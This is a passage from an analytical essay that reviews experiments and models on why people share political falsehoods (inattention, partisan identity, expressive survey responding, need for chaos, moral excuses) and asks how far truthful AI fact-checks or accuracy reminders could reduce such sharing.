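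The two camps then worked together. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, published in 2024, reports 70 different analyses of 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. Prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses. In about half of them, the improvement was somewhat smaller for Republicans or Trump voters than for Democrats or Clinton and Biden voters, and the difference was clear for prompts that asked people to rate a single headline. These results rule out the idea that conservatives as a group don't care about accuracy, but people like Petra may still be more common among conservatives than among liberals.

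Accuracy prompts therefore have a real but small effect. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* reports that the prompts also improved the quality of the news people shared in a more realistic setting, without changing how often people shared social posts or liked things. A small effect on each person might add up, because a post that one person holds back never reaches followers who would have passed it on. In simulations by Pennycook and colleagues, a 10 percent drop in the probability of sharing a falsehood reduced the number of people who saw it by 10 to 40 percent, depending on the network. These simulations assume that people stay just as careful when they see fewer falsehoods.

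### Attention as a choice

In Pennycook and colleagues' main model, the situation determines what people notice. *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (Danenberg and Fudenberg, 2026) instead treats attention as a choice. Checking a story takes effort, so people check more when they expect to find something wrong.

In their model, one user at a time comes across a random story, sees how interesting it is and decides how much attention to pay. A user who pays no attention has a probability θ of missing that a false story is false, where θ represents how credible false stories are. An attention level of *a*, between 0 and 1, reduces this probability to θ(1 − a) but lowers the user's payoff by *ca*², where *c* is how laborious checking is. Stories that users share become more common on the platform, so one user's carelessness affects what later users see. The model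 has no one like Petra, since its users never share a story they know is false.

If sharing is worthwhile at all, the best level of attention works out as

a = θqL / 2c

where *q* is the proportion of false stories among those that are equally interesting, and *L* is how much the user loses by sharing one. Attention is therefore proportional to how common falsehoods are. Take the simple case where L = 2c, so that a = θq, and let θ be 0.8. If half of the stories are false, attention is 0.4 and the user passes on 48 percent of the false stories they meet. If only a tenth are false, attention drops to 0.08 and they pass on 74 percent. They still share fewer falsehoods in total (about 7 for every 100 stories they see, down from 24), but the reduction is smaller than it would have been had they stayed alert.

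Flagging false stories can even lead users to share more of them. Suppose that 70 percent of stories are false and that, without flags, an inattentive user can't recognize any of them as false (θ = 1). Attention is then 0.7, and the user shares 30 percent of the false stories. If the platform flags a fifth of them, θ falls to 0.8 and attention to 0.56, because the user now expects the platform to catch some false stories. The user then shares 35 percent of them. In this example, the platform would have to flag more than 57 percent of false stories for the user to share fewer of them than with no flags.

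Relaxed attention can outweigh the benefit of flags in this way only if more than half of the stories at some level of interest are false. Few people's feeds are that bad, although the proportion could be that high for a particular rumour or topic. More generally, the model predicts that falsehoods can be hard to eliminate. For some parameter values, they remain a significant share of the stories on the platform even as the supply of new falsehoods approaches zero, because users keep sharing the very interesting ones.

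This is theory, and it assumes that users know how much of what they see is false. Their impressions may be far out of date. But there is experimental evidence for a related problem, the "implied truth effect". When some false headlines carry warnings, people find the false headlines without warnings more believable.

The two models also make different predictions about how long a reminder should work. If Omar was merely distracted, a reminder returns his attention to a standard he wants to apply. If he has decided that checking isn't worth the trouble, a reminder gives him no reason to change his mind, and its effect should fade unless it makes checking easier or the consequences of mistakes worse. The Twitter experiment followed people for only 24 hours after the message, which is too short to distinguish the two models.

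### Reminding rather than informing

If inattention explains much of the sharing of falsehoods, an AI system could help without knowing whether a claim is true. When Omar is about to share the post, the system could ask him how accurate he thinks it is and leave the decision to him. It could do this for claims nobody has checked yet, and he would not need to trust its verdicts.

Some evidence suggests that the reminder matters more than the information that comes with it. In *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online*, four tips for spotting false news improved discernment by about 3 percentage points, no more than rating one unrelated headline did. The tips were general, so this doesn't show that specific facts, such as the senator's voting record, would be useless. Participants who rated a series of headlines and learned after each one whether they were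 right improved by about 6 points. They may have learned from the feedback, or the repetition may have been a stronger reminder.

Of the 100 shared headlines, a question before every share would prevent roughly 51 at most, and a light prompt perhaps 10. Neither would help with the 33 that people believed. An accurate fact-check that appeared just before people shared could make Omar stop to think and also tell Ruth that the claim is false. If everyone trusted it, it could prevent up to 84 shares. Premise 2, that the remedies only supply correct information, would then be wrong, because up to 51 of those shares would be prevented by the reminder to think. A correction that Omar saw a day later would come too late to stop his share.

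A system that labels most false posts may also lead Omar to assume that unlabelled posts are safe. It could counter this by sometimes asking about unlabelled posts too. But people may stop noticing a question they see every day, so the system would probably have to vary the wording and ask sparingly.

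## Group identity and partisan hostility

Pennycook and colleagues found that some people who are asked whether a headline is accurate are still willing to share it after calling it false. Petra would be one of them. She shares the post about the senator out of an identity motive, the wish to support one's own group or damage a rival one.

This motive can make people believe a falsehood that suits their side, as Ruth might if she dislikes the senator, or share one they don't believe, as Petra does. Only the second effect supports premise 1, which concerns knowing and indifferent sharers. Evidence that partisans share more falsehoods about their opponents could reflect either effect, unless researchers also find out what those partisans believed.

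### Hostility and sharing on Twitter

Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing*, surveyed over 2,300 American Twitter users and matched their answers to what they had shared. The survey covered respondents' feelings about each party, their political knowledge and their tendency to reason analytically instead of following intuition. Three of the researchers summarise the results in Brookings' *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news*. Of 2.7 million tweets, 85,344 linked to national news sites, and 3,269 of those (about 4 percent) linked to sites with a history of publishing fake news.

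Hostility towards the other party strongly predicted who shared links to fake news sites, especially among Republicans. Political knowledge and analytic reasoning were largely unrelated to sharing them. The researchers concluded that partisan polarization explains the sharing of fake news much better than ignorance does.

The "ignorance" account includes inattention, but the survey measured lasting traits, and inattention can be a momentary lapse. Someone could know a great deal about politics, reason well when they try, and still share a post without considering whether it is true. The results are therefore better evidence against confusion than against inattention as explanations for sharing falsehoods.

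The data also don't show that hostile partisans knew the stories were false. Hostility predicted sharing from mainstream outlets too, so hostile partisans seem to share unflattering news about their opponents whether or not it is true, and they could believe all of it. The data don't show that hostility caused the sharing, either. A third factor, such as a strong interest in politics, could make people both more hostile and more active in posting news. One of the researchers told PsyPost, in *New study suggests that people share fake news on Twitter*, that they were "reluctant to make strong causal claims" for this reason.

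Another limitation is that the researchers classified websites, not stories. An accurate article from a site with a bad record counted as fake news, and a false article from a mainstream newspaper did not. A post like Petra's would not have counted at all because it has no link.

Republicans shared more fake news than Democrats, and the researchers suggest that this was partly because mainstream news contained less material for attacking Democrats than for attacking Republicans. They analysed the tone of more than 500,000 headlines from popular news sites. Centrist and pro-Democratic outlets wrote more negatively about Republican politicians than about Democratic ones, while mainstream pro-Republican outlets were equally negative about both. Only the pro-Republican fake news sites were consistently harsher about Democrats. The researchers add that the coverage may have reflected unusual events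 during Donald Trump's presidency rather than media bias.

If supply matters this much, truthful AI might influence Petra in a way that is missing from the pessimistic argument. Suppose the system told her about an unpopular vote that the senator actually cast. Petra might share that instead of the false story, since it would serve her purpose and be harder to dispute. Correct information would then have changed what she shared without changing her belief about the hospitals, contrary to premise 3. This would work only if the true story were damaging enough to compete with the false one. Even then, according to the Brookings article, a feed of true but one-sided stories can give a distorted picture of the other party.

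### Changing how people feel about opponents

If hostility causes people to share false news, making them less hostile should make them share less of it. Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, a study of 785 American partisans who shared political news online. Participants played two rounds of a game with someone they believed supported the other party. The other player, whom the researchers had invented, decided how much money to give them. Half the participants received $8 in each round and the rest received nothing. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to share true and false headlines, on a scale from 1 to 6.

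Playing against the generous opponent reduced participants' hostility, measured as the gap between their feelings about the two parties. The researchers estimate that the reduction was large enough to undo about seven years of rising hostility between ordinary Democrats and Republicans. But it did not measurably change what people wanted to share. Willingness to share false headlines was 0.12 points higher after the generous game than after the mean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

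This is better evidence about causation than the Twitter data, but the game changed hostility by only 0.15 standard deviations. The 95 percent confidence interval for its effect on false headlines runs from a fall of about 0.05 points to a rise of 0.28. If the effect is proportional to the change in hostility, reducing hostility by one standard deviation could lower willingness to share by up to 0.3 points. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of hostility but not a modest one.

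An earlier draft, *The Effects of Accuracy Salience and Affective Polarization on Truth Discernment* by Calianos, Byles and colleagues, reports results separately for headlines that suited each party. After the mean game, participants rated false headlines that suited their own party about one point higher than those that suited the other party. After the generous game, the gap was 0.8, although this change could also be due to chance. The gap narrowed mainly because participants were more willing to share falsehoods that suited the other party. They were only slightly less willing to share those that suited their own.

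The draft suggests that sharing news may be more political than personal. Petra might come to like a neighbour who votes for the senator and still want the senator to lose. Reducing her dislike of the other party's voters would then not remove her reason for sharing the post. The experiment tests hostility, which is only one part of the identity motive.

Hostility might also affect belief. Jenke (2024) used the same game and concluded from a statistical model that reducing hostility makes people less likely to believe misinformation. However, Calianos and colleagues found no direct effect of the game on belief in Jenke's data, and they note that Jenke's conclusion does not hold if the model's assumptions are more than moderately wrong. So far, there is little experimental evidence that hostility makes people believe or share falsehoods.

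### Sharing with a like-minded audience

People may also share partisan stories because they expect their followers to approve. Marie and Petersen (2025), in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, studied 1,308 Twitter users from Osmundsen's project who had described their followers' politics. For each standard deviation increase in how like-minded their followers were, users shared about 1.5 times as many stories from reliable sites that suited their own side.

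The results for unreliable sites depended on which list of sites the researchers used. In one statistical model, people shared 1.7 times as many links for each standard deviation with one list and about half as many with another, although the second result was not quite significant. The Twitter data included too few links to these sites to show whether like-minded followers encourage people to share false news.

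Marie and Petersen then ran two experiments. They asked Americans to imagine a Facebook group devoted to a hobby, whose members were strong supporters of one party and praised people who agreed with them. In the second experiment, 1,637 participants said whether they might share each of 16 political stories with the group. When the group was on their own side rather than the other side, participants were more willing to share stories that suited their party:

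| Type of story | Increase in willingness to share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| True, not hostile to opponents | 17 |
| True and hostile | 13 |
| False, not hostile | 10 |
| False and hostile | 6 |

A friendly audience therefore increased the sharing of false stories, but it increased the sharing of true stories more. The smallest increase was for false attacks on opponents, the kind Petra likes to share. This may partly be because few people would share such stories with anyone, which limits how much effect the audience can have. A demand effect is also possible, since participants read in the scenario that the group would like them if they posted what it wanted to hear.

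Participants also rated possible reasons for sharing. The highest-rated were that the story was true, that it affirmed their moral convictions and that the audience could help to check it. Winning the group's approval and mobilising it for a cause both scored below the midpoint of the scale, although participants rated both higher when the audience was friendly. People may not notice or admit that they want approval, so these ratings probably understate its influence.

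The researchers did not ask whether participants believed the stories. They acknowledge that some participants may have knowingly shared false ones, but by default they interpret the results as showing that people usually thought the stories were true or plausible enough. If so, a like-minded audience mostly affects which of their beliefs people express, and a trusted correction could still stop many people from sharing a falsehood.

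### Pleasing an audience with known falsehoods

One experiment removes the uncertainty about what people believed. Thaler (2023), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, paired American social media users as senders and receivers. The receiver first read a factual question, such as whether immigrants commit crimes at a higher rate than US citizens, and said how likely each of two answers was to be correct. The sender learned the correct answer, then chose whether to send the receiver a true or a false message about it. The receiver then rated how likely the message was to be true. Some senders, chosen at random, earned more money if the receiver rated their message as truthful. The rating did not affect the other senders' pay.

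Paying people to seem truthful raised the proportion of false messages they sent by 7.3 percentage points, from about 21 to 29 percent. Paid senders were also 7.1 points more likely to send a false message when the falsehood favored the receiver's party than when the truth did, even among receivers who had given the same initial answer. The senders apparently expected partisans to trust good news about their own party. A second experiment, designed to test this explanation, found an effect twice as large. Most senders in that experiment were willing to pay to learn the receiver's party, and they used this information to send more falsehoods. Receivers were no more suspicious of senders who had an incentive to please them.

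These senders knew the truth, so giving them correct information would have achieved nothing. But they tailored their messages to the receiver's politics for money, and unpaid senders did not. The experiment therefore shows that people will knowingly spread partisan falsehoods when paid to. It doesn't show how often people do so out of loyalty to their own side, or whether likes and praise motivate people as much as money.

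Thaler's experiment also suggests that platforms should be careful about whom they ask to judge honesty. Thaler notes that Facebook let users report news as false and by 2018 had begun to assign users a credibility score. If such a score depends on what other users find believable, it can reward people for telling their audience what it wants to hear. A score based on accurate fact-checks would not have this problem. If the receivers in Thaler's experiment had been able to consult a reliable AI system before rating the messages, sending a false one would usually have cost the sender money.

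### Absurd claims as proof of loyalty

Some political falsehoods seem too outlandish to persuade anyone. In *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*, the philosopher Dan Williams suggests that groups may embrace claims that outsiders find absurd because accepting them demonstrates commitment to the group. Hear This Idea's write-up of an interview with him, *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, explains the reasoning.

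According to this argument, people want their group to recognise them as members because membership brings benefits such as status and protection. But anyone can claim to be loyal, including people who would leave as soon as membership became inconvenient. A more convincing sign of loyalty is something only a committed member would find worth doing. Professing an absurd claim can be such a sign because outsiders will think less of anyone who does it. Professing a plausible claim is much weaker evidence of loyalty, since outsiders might also accept it.

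In this argument, a person professes a claim if *b*, the value they place on the group's acceptance, is greater than *s*, the standing they would lose with outsiders. Suppose *b* is 5 for Petra and 2 for a lukewarm supporter of her party. If *s* is 1 for a plausible accusation against the senator, both will share it, and their friends won't be able to tell from this who is more committed. For the claim that the senator died years ago and an actress has replaced her, *s* might be 3. Only Petra will share that claim, so sharing it shows that she is more committed.

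On this theory, a fact-check could reduce the number of people who share a false post but give the most committed supporters a new reason to share it. Suppose a visible correction raises the penalty for sharing the hospital post from 1 to 3. The lukewarm supporter stops sharing it, but Petra continues, and her post is now better evidence of her loyalty.

The argument supports premise 1 only if people profess absurd claims without believing them, but Williams's own version is mainly about people who come to believe them. He argues that keeping up a pretence takes effort and feels inauthentic, while a mistaken political belief rarely harms the person who holds it, because one person has so little influence over policy. It may therefore be easier to come to believe the claim, usually without being aware of the motive. Levy (2024) cites the philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini and the cognitive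 scientist Hugo Mercier for an alternative view, that many people are only signalling and far fewer believe the claims than seem to. Levy adds that others may sincerely report an attitude that they mistake for a belief.

In 2016 tens of thousands of people endorsed "Pizzagate", a conspiracy theory that linked senior Democrats to human trafficking in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. According to Hear This Idea, apparently only one of them called the police or went to the restaurant to check, and most of the others did no more than leave one-star reviews online. Such a mild response to what they said was an ongoing crime suggests that many of them did not believe the theory in the ordinary sense. But people often fail to act on their beliefs, especially when acting is risky or they assume someone else will.

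A more basic objection is that most partisans share plausible stories. In Marie and Petersen's Twitter data, links to reliable news sites were about 43 times as common as links to unreliable ones. Accuracy prompts also reduce sharing most for the least plausible headlines, so implausibility tends to put people off when they stop to think. Marie and Petersen found that a like-minded audience increased the sharing of true stories more than false ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts if absurdity is the attraction. Their false stories may not have been absurd enough to test the theory properly. The theory may still explain why Pizzagate appeals to some people, but it poorly explains the appeal of an ordinary false claim about how a senator voted.

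### Partisans who correct falsehoods

Strong partisans care at least somewhat about accuracy. In Calianos and colleagues' draft, an accuracy prompt improved discernment among strong partisans by 0.18 points on the six-point scale. The estimates for weaker partisans and people who leaned towards a party were about half as large, though the differences could be due to chance. The prompt contains no facts about the headlines, so this result doesn't show whether strong partisans would believe a fact-check that contradicted their side.

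Hostility can also motivate people to provide corrections. Martel, Allen and colleagues, in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, showed 2,380 Americans a feed of headlines and asked them to flag any they thought were false and explain why. They also studied Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write corrections that appear publicly once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. In both settings, more politically motivated people contributed more. They were also more biased about which posts they flagged, yet at least as good as others at flagging false posts rather than true ones.

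Biased flagging can still be accurate because flagging takes effort. Suppose a partisan flags a post only when their motivation exceeds 3. Wanting to correct falsehoods adds 2 if the post is false, and wanting to embarrass opponents adds 2 if the post favours the other party. A false post from the other side then scores 4 and gets a flag. A false post from the partisan's own side scores 2, as does a true post from the other side, so neither gets a flag. The partisan flags only opponents' posts, but every flag is correct. For someone who cares just as much about accuracy but not about politics, no post scores above 2, so they flag nothing. If wanting to embarrass opponents adds more than 3, the partisan also flags true posts from the other side.

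One of the senator's supporters might therefore correct Petra's post, or ask an AI system to check it, because it attacks their side. But that person has to see the post first. Most of the Twitter users Marie and Petersen studied thought their followers largely shared their politics. If Petra's friends all detest the senator too, none of them has a partisan reason to correct her. An automatic fact-check could help most with posts like hers, which opponents rarely see.

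## Expression, disruption and moral points

If a researcher asks Petra whether the senator voted to close the hospitals, she may say yes for the same reason she shared the post, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that she believes it, as Ruth does. Giving an answer one does not believe, to show support or hostility, is called expressive responding. If it is common, surveys exaggerate how many people are confused, and *k*, the fraction of false shares that are knowing or indifferent, is larger than it seems.

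Malka and Adelman (2022) point out in *Expressive Survey Responding* that the term covers only answers that are both expressive and insincere. Ruth may have come to believe the claim because she dislikes the senator, but she does believe it, so her answer is sincere and she could still learn something new from a correction.

### The inauguration photographs

The clearest evidence of expressive responding comes from a survey question that anyone could answer by looking. In January 2017 the White House press secretary claimed that Donald Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs showed a much bigger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009. Within days, Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults using a photograph of each crowd (*This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, 2017).

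Half the participants had to say which photograph came from which inauguration. Among Trump voters, 41 percent got this wrong, compared with 8 percent of Clinton voters and 21 percent of people who hadn't voted. Many of these mistakes could have been honest, since someone who had never seen the photographs might guess that the president they liked had drawn the larger crowd. The other half only had to say which photograph showed more people. Fifteen percent of Trump voters chose the emptier one, compared with 2 percent of Clinton voters and 3 percent of nonvoters.

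If the 3 percent error rate among nonvoters reflects ordinary carelessness, about 12 percent of Trump voters gave an answer they could see was false. Some may have wanted to annoy the researchers rather than support Trump, but their answers would still be insincere. The correct answer contradicted the president they had voted for, yet 85 percent of Trump voters gave it.

*Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump* (Ross and Levy, 2023) repeated the test more than two years after the inauguration and found the same pattern, with a smaller difference. *Expressive responding* (Dolan, 2024) reports that strong Republicans among the 1,018 participants were more likely to choose the wrong photograph than those who only leaned Republican. Participants who chose it were also more likely to endorse the claim that Obama is the Antichrist. That association is weak evidence, because people who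 click at random will sometimes do both, but random clicking doesn't easily explain why Republicans made the mistake more often than Democrats.

This method works only if no honest and attentive person could give the wrong answer. Few political falsehoods are that obvious. A claim about how a senator voted, for example, can't be checked by looking at a photograph. For less obvious claims, researchers need another way to separate people who believe a falsehood from people who only say they do.

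### Paying for correct answers

One way to test whether people believe the false answers they give is to pay them for correct ones. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) asked Americans factual questions that tend to divide the parties, and rewarded some of them for correct answers. In the first experiment, Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed by an average of 11.8 percent of the scale. A chance to win a $200 gift certificate reduced the gap to 5.3 percent. In the second, the gap was 14.5 percent without payment, 5.8 percent with payment for correct answers, and 2.8 percent when participants could also earn money by admitting that they didn't know. Participants chose "don't know" about half the time when they were paid for it. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gulf between the parties "may be more illusory than real".

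A simple model shows why payment might work. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which favours the respondent's party. Let *p* be the probability that the respondent gives to the favourable answer being correct, *b* the pleasure of giving it, measured in dollars, and *m* the payment for a correct answer. The favourable answer is then worth b + pm and the other answer is worth (1 − p)m, so the respondent gives the other answer when

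m(1 − 2p) > b

Suppose *b* is 50 cents for everyone. Petra is certain that the vote never happened, so *p* is 0 and any payment above 50 cents makes her say it didn't happen. Someone who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it happened needs more than $2.50 to give that answer. Ruth thinks it probably happened, so no payment changes her answer. On this reasoning, anyone who changes their answer for money didn't believe their original answer.

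But the researcher decides which answer is correct, so anyone who wants the money has to bet on the researcher's opinion. Suppose Ruth is 90 percent sure that the vote happened but sees only a 20 percent chance that the researcher will agree, because academics trust official records and she doesn't. With a payment of $1, giving the answer she believes is worth 50 cents to her plus an expected payment of 20 cents, or 70 cents in total. The other answer is worth 80 cents, so she switches. The payment that exposes Petra's insincerity therefore makes Ruth look insincere too.

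Malka and Adelman raise further doubts about the results. Someone who doesn't know the answer may honestly guess that their own party is right, then choose "don't know" once that option earns money. This narrows the gap between the parties even though nobody was lying. Also, if people had known the truth and hidden it, one would expect payment for correct answers to make their answers more accurate, but in Bullock's data it didn't.

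Most of these questions also concerned facts that few people argue about, such as how much the government spends servicing its debt. Malka and Adelman describe later experiments by Peterson and Iyengar on more divisive claims, including whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. The gaps between the parties were mostly 30 to 50 percentage points, and payment reduced them by about a third. On questions about COVID-19, payments of up to a dollar did not reduce the gaps.

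Graham (2026), in *Partisan Expressive Responding*, reanalysed data from 44 American studies that used payment or other methods to discourage insincere answers. On average, these methods reduced the gap between the parties from 19 to 14 percent of the scale, so about three quarters of it remained. Payment reduced the gap by about a third, more than most other methods did, but it is also more likely to make people guess what the researcher thinks.

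Graham adds that some of the reduction may not involve lying. Many people have no settled belief about a topic until someone asks, and then they work out an answer from whatever comes to mind. A man asked about the senator might reason that she is bad for veterans, so she probably voted to close the hospitals. Payment may make him think harder and remember that the local hospital has just expanded. He resembles Omar more than Petra, and a correction or even a reminder to think could help him. If the reduction came mainly from committed partisans cheering for their side, it should be larger among strong partisans, but Graham found little sign of this.

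### People who mean it

Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, looked for insincerity behind well-known political rumours and found little. He ran several experiments on Republicans who said that Obama was a Muslim and Democrats who said that the government had been involved in the attacks of September 11, 2001. He tried different ways of encouraging honesty, though not payment, and none changed how many people endorsed these claims.

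The most thorough test, in Graham and Yair's *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (2022), concerns the false claim that Joe Biden won the 2020 election only because of fraud. Graham and Yair used several methods because each could miss something. They first asked people to put their feelings aside and say what they believed to be true, which changed Republicans' average answer by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second version of this request, which added that people sometimes choose answers they don't believe, raised the average by 0.02, a difference that could be due to chance.

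Some participants also had the chance to say that electing Biden was the wrong decision, or that there had been a lot of fraud, before they were asked whether fraud had decided the result. If people had endorsed the claim that fraud decided the result only to express one of these other opinions, they should have endorsed it less after expressing that opinion directly, but they did not.

Another method let people respond without revealing which statements they agreed with. One group saw four statements about the election and said how many they agreed with. A second group did the same with those four statements plus the claim about Biden. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agreed with the claim. By this estimate, 52.7 percent of Republicans agreed, compared with 55 percent of those asked directly. The estimate is imprecise, and the true gap between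 these percentages could be as large as 12 points, which would make about a fifth of the direct endorsements insincere.

Finally, Graham and Yair offered bets that did not depend on what researchers thought. In late November 2020, when Trump and his allies were predicting that evidence of fraud would keep him in office, 26.6 percent of the Republicans surveyed said he would still be president on January 21. All respondents then chose between two tickets for a $100 prize draw, one that could win only if Trump was president on that date and one that could win only if Biden was. Among Republicans, 20.9 percent chose the Trump ticket, so about a fifth of the original predictions seem to have been insincere. In July 2021, when a rumour spread that Trump would return to office by the end of August, 14.9 percent of Republicans predicted this without a prize at stake and 14.5 percent with one.

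These bets avoid the problem of respondents guessing what the researcher believes, because events would show who was right. But a ticket in a prize draw is worth much less than the prize, so some people may have given up a few cents to support Trump. The bets also tested predictions about Trump's return, and someone could sincerely believe in the fraud while doubting that the courts would do anything about it. Still, the four methods have different weaknesses, and all four suggest that most people who endorsed the claim meant it.

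*Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a more recent experiment with similar results. Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict economic statistics that the government had not yet published. Without payment, Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats. With a $2 bonus for a correct prediction, the gap was 0.38, a decrease that could be due to chance. People who could earn the bonus did spend longer on the questions and look up more information.

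People can sincerely endorse a false claim without being sure of it. In Graham and Yair's surveys, only about half of those who endorsed the fraud claim were confident of it, while the others thought it was probably true. Confidence in many other false claims is even lower. *Measuring Misperceptions* reports that people who give survey answers with low or middling certainty are close to guessing blindly. These people aren't lying, but they believe the claims only weakly, so a trusted source might easily change their minds.

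Expressive responding therefore probably makes *k* somewhat larger than surveys suggest, but not many times larger. Of the 100 false shares that Pennycook and colleagues classified, 33 were of headlines that people had rated accurate and 16 were of headlines they had rated inaccurate. If a fifth of the 33 accurate ratings were insincere, as in the November bet, about 7 more shares would count as knowing, for a total of 23. A fifth may be too low for headlines, since Graham's review found relatively strong evidence of expressive responding about recent news.

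People may also be more inclined to express party loyalty on social media than in a survey that pays for accuracy. Malka and Adelman describe an experiment by Robbett and Matthews in which participants earned money for correct answers to political questions. The gap between the parties was about 5 percentage points when each person's pay depended on their own answer, and about 13 when it depended on a group's majority vote being right. A single vote rarely decided the outcome, so voting out of loyalty barely reduced a person's expected earnings. Sharing one post is similar, because it is unlikely to affect who wins an election or what the government does.

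Even a successful correction may not change people's motives. Malka and Adelman cite research by Bisgaard in which partisans accepted bad economic news about their own side's government, then decided that the government was not responsible for the economy. Ruth might likewise accept that the vote never happened but look for another reason to dislike the senator. She would stop sharing this post but might share other false ones, so a study of a single post would overstate how much the correction reduced the falsehood she shares overall.

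### Disruption

Petra wants one side to lose, but some people may share political falsehoods without having a side. A man might share both the post about the senator and an equally false attack on her opponent because he thinks the whole system deserves to collapse. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, argue that a need for chaos motivates people like him. In their account, this need develops when people who want status feel that society has pushed them aside. They may hope to gain status if the existing order collapses.

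The researchers measured the need for chaos by asking people how much they agreed with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". In eight studies of Americans, people who agreed more were also more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians. Need for chaos still strongly predicted this willingness after the researchers accounted for partisan motives, so partisanship alone doesn't explain it.

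The scale has weaknesses. Few people sincerely want society to burn, so random answers could produce part of this correlation. They could also have affected the survey in which 14 percent of Americans said they share political information that may be false. Agreement with the statement about burning may be expressive responding too. A man who has just lost his job might agree because he is angry, without wanting any actual destruction.

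High scorers may also have different motives. Arceneaux and colleagues (2021), in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, analysed surveys from Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, and found signs that some people want to tear society down to rebuild it, while others enjoy destruction for its own sake. Those who want to rebuild may sincerely believe the rumours they share, since people who think the political system is rotten have reason to believe the worst about politicians. A correction could change their minds if they trusted its source, but they may be too alienated to trust most sources.

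Someone who enjoys destruction may never have decided whether the rumour is true, because it serves his purpose either way. A correction would influence him only if it made the post less disruptive. If a note below the post stops his followers from getting angry at the senator, he has less reason to share the post. But if they start arguing about the note, he may enjoy that just as much.

### Moral points

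The veteran, by contrast, knows that there was no vote but shares the post because he thinks the senator has neglected people like him. Effron (2018), in *It Could Have Been True*, studied how people excuse statements they know are false. He showed 2,783 Americans political claims and told them, correctly, that the claims were false. One was that Trump's inauguration had drawn a bigger crowd than Obama's. Half of the participants first considered how each claim could have been true, for example whether better weather would have brought more people to Trump's inauguration. All of the participants then judged how unethical it was to make each claim.

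Imagining how a falsehood could have been true made people judge it less harshly if it suited their politics. Trump's supporters and opponents both showed the effect. Everyone knew the claims were false, so the exercise changed what they were willing to excuse rather than what they believed.

Considering how a falsehood might come true can also make telling it seem less unethical. *It Might Become True* (Helgason and Effron, 2022) reports this finding from six studies with 3,607 participants. In one case, a friend had listed a skill he didn't have on his CV, and some participants considered that he could take a course in it. Thinking this way made people more inclined to share falsehoods on social media, too. Helgason and Effron suggest that people who imagine a falsehood coming true see more truth in its gist, the general point it conveys, even if they still reject the literal claim.

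Voters also make such allowances for politicians. Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018), in *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, asked Trump voters about his claim that global warming was a Chinese hoax. Many treated it as a symbolic protest against the elite rather than a statement of fact. The researchers then ran experiments with an invented college election. A candidate who told an obvious lie seemed more authentic to participants whose group had reason to see the college's leaders as illegitimate. To them, openly breaking the rules showed that the candidate was on their side.

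Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When Truth Trumps Facts*, found that voters in both American parties defended statements they recognised as false if the statements came from politicians they supported and seemed to them to convey a more important truth. This does not show how often people share known falsehoods, and defending a politician one has already voted for may be easier than spreading a falsehood under one's own name.

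A correction would influence the veteran only if it addressed the gist, perhaps by showing that the senator had secured more money for the hospitals. If this persuaded him to delete the post, it would be another counterexample to premise 3, since his belief about the vote would not have changed. An AI system could supply such evidence if it recognised his point and that point was wrong. If the senator really has neglected the hospitals, the system could only offer him a true story to share instead, as it might for Petra. If his excuse is that she will probably vote to close them next year, the system could not disprove this by citing her past votes.

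### Interesting or useful if true

Other people share a claim because it would matter if it were true. In three experiments, Altay, de Araujo and Mercier (2022), *If This Account Is True, It Is Most Enormously Wonderful*, asked 904 participants to rate how accurate true and false news stories seemed, how interesting they would be if true, and how likely the participants would be to share them. Participants were more willing to share stories that seemed accurate, but also stories that would be interesting if true. They rated the false stories as less accurate than the true ones but more interesting if true. This suggests that people sometimes share a story because it would be interesting if true, even though they doubt it, although they may also rate a story as interesting because they already want to share it.

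This differs from indifference to the truth, because the person's reason for sharing depends on the chance that the story is true. Let *p* be that chance, *V* the value of passing on the story if it is true, and *L* the cost of passing it on if it is false. Sharing is worthwhile when pV is greater than (1 − p)L, which means when

p > L / (V + L)

Suppose *L* is 1. A person should share a dull story with a *V* of 1 only if it is more likely true than false. They should share a story with a *V* of 15 whenever its chance of being true is above about 6 percent. A warning that the town's tap water is poisonous might have a *V* of 99, so a chance of just over 1 percent would be enough.

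A correction can therefore stop this kind of sharing, but it has to be very convincing. For example, the man who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the senator voted to close the hospitals might half trust an AI fact-check and lower this to one in ten. He would still share the post when *V* is 15. The more important a claim would be if true, the more certain he has to be that it is false before he keeps quiet. A correction could also work by making him think about *L*, for instance by pointing out that false alarms about hospitals may cause patients to miss appointments.

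*Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (Sohail, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 41 low-income adults that began with 30 interviews. Many interviewees felt a duty to protect relatives and friends by sharing warnings about dangers such as financial scams. One explained, "We send it to each other so that no one falls into trouble." They often had not decided whether a warning was true. Checking it against established news channels could take 15 to 20 minutes by one person's estimate, so few did this, and many relied on whether they trusted the sender.

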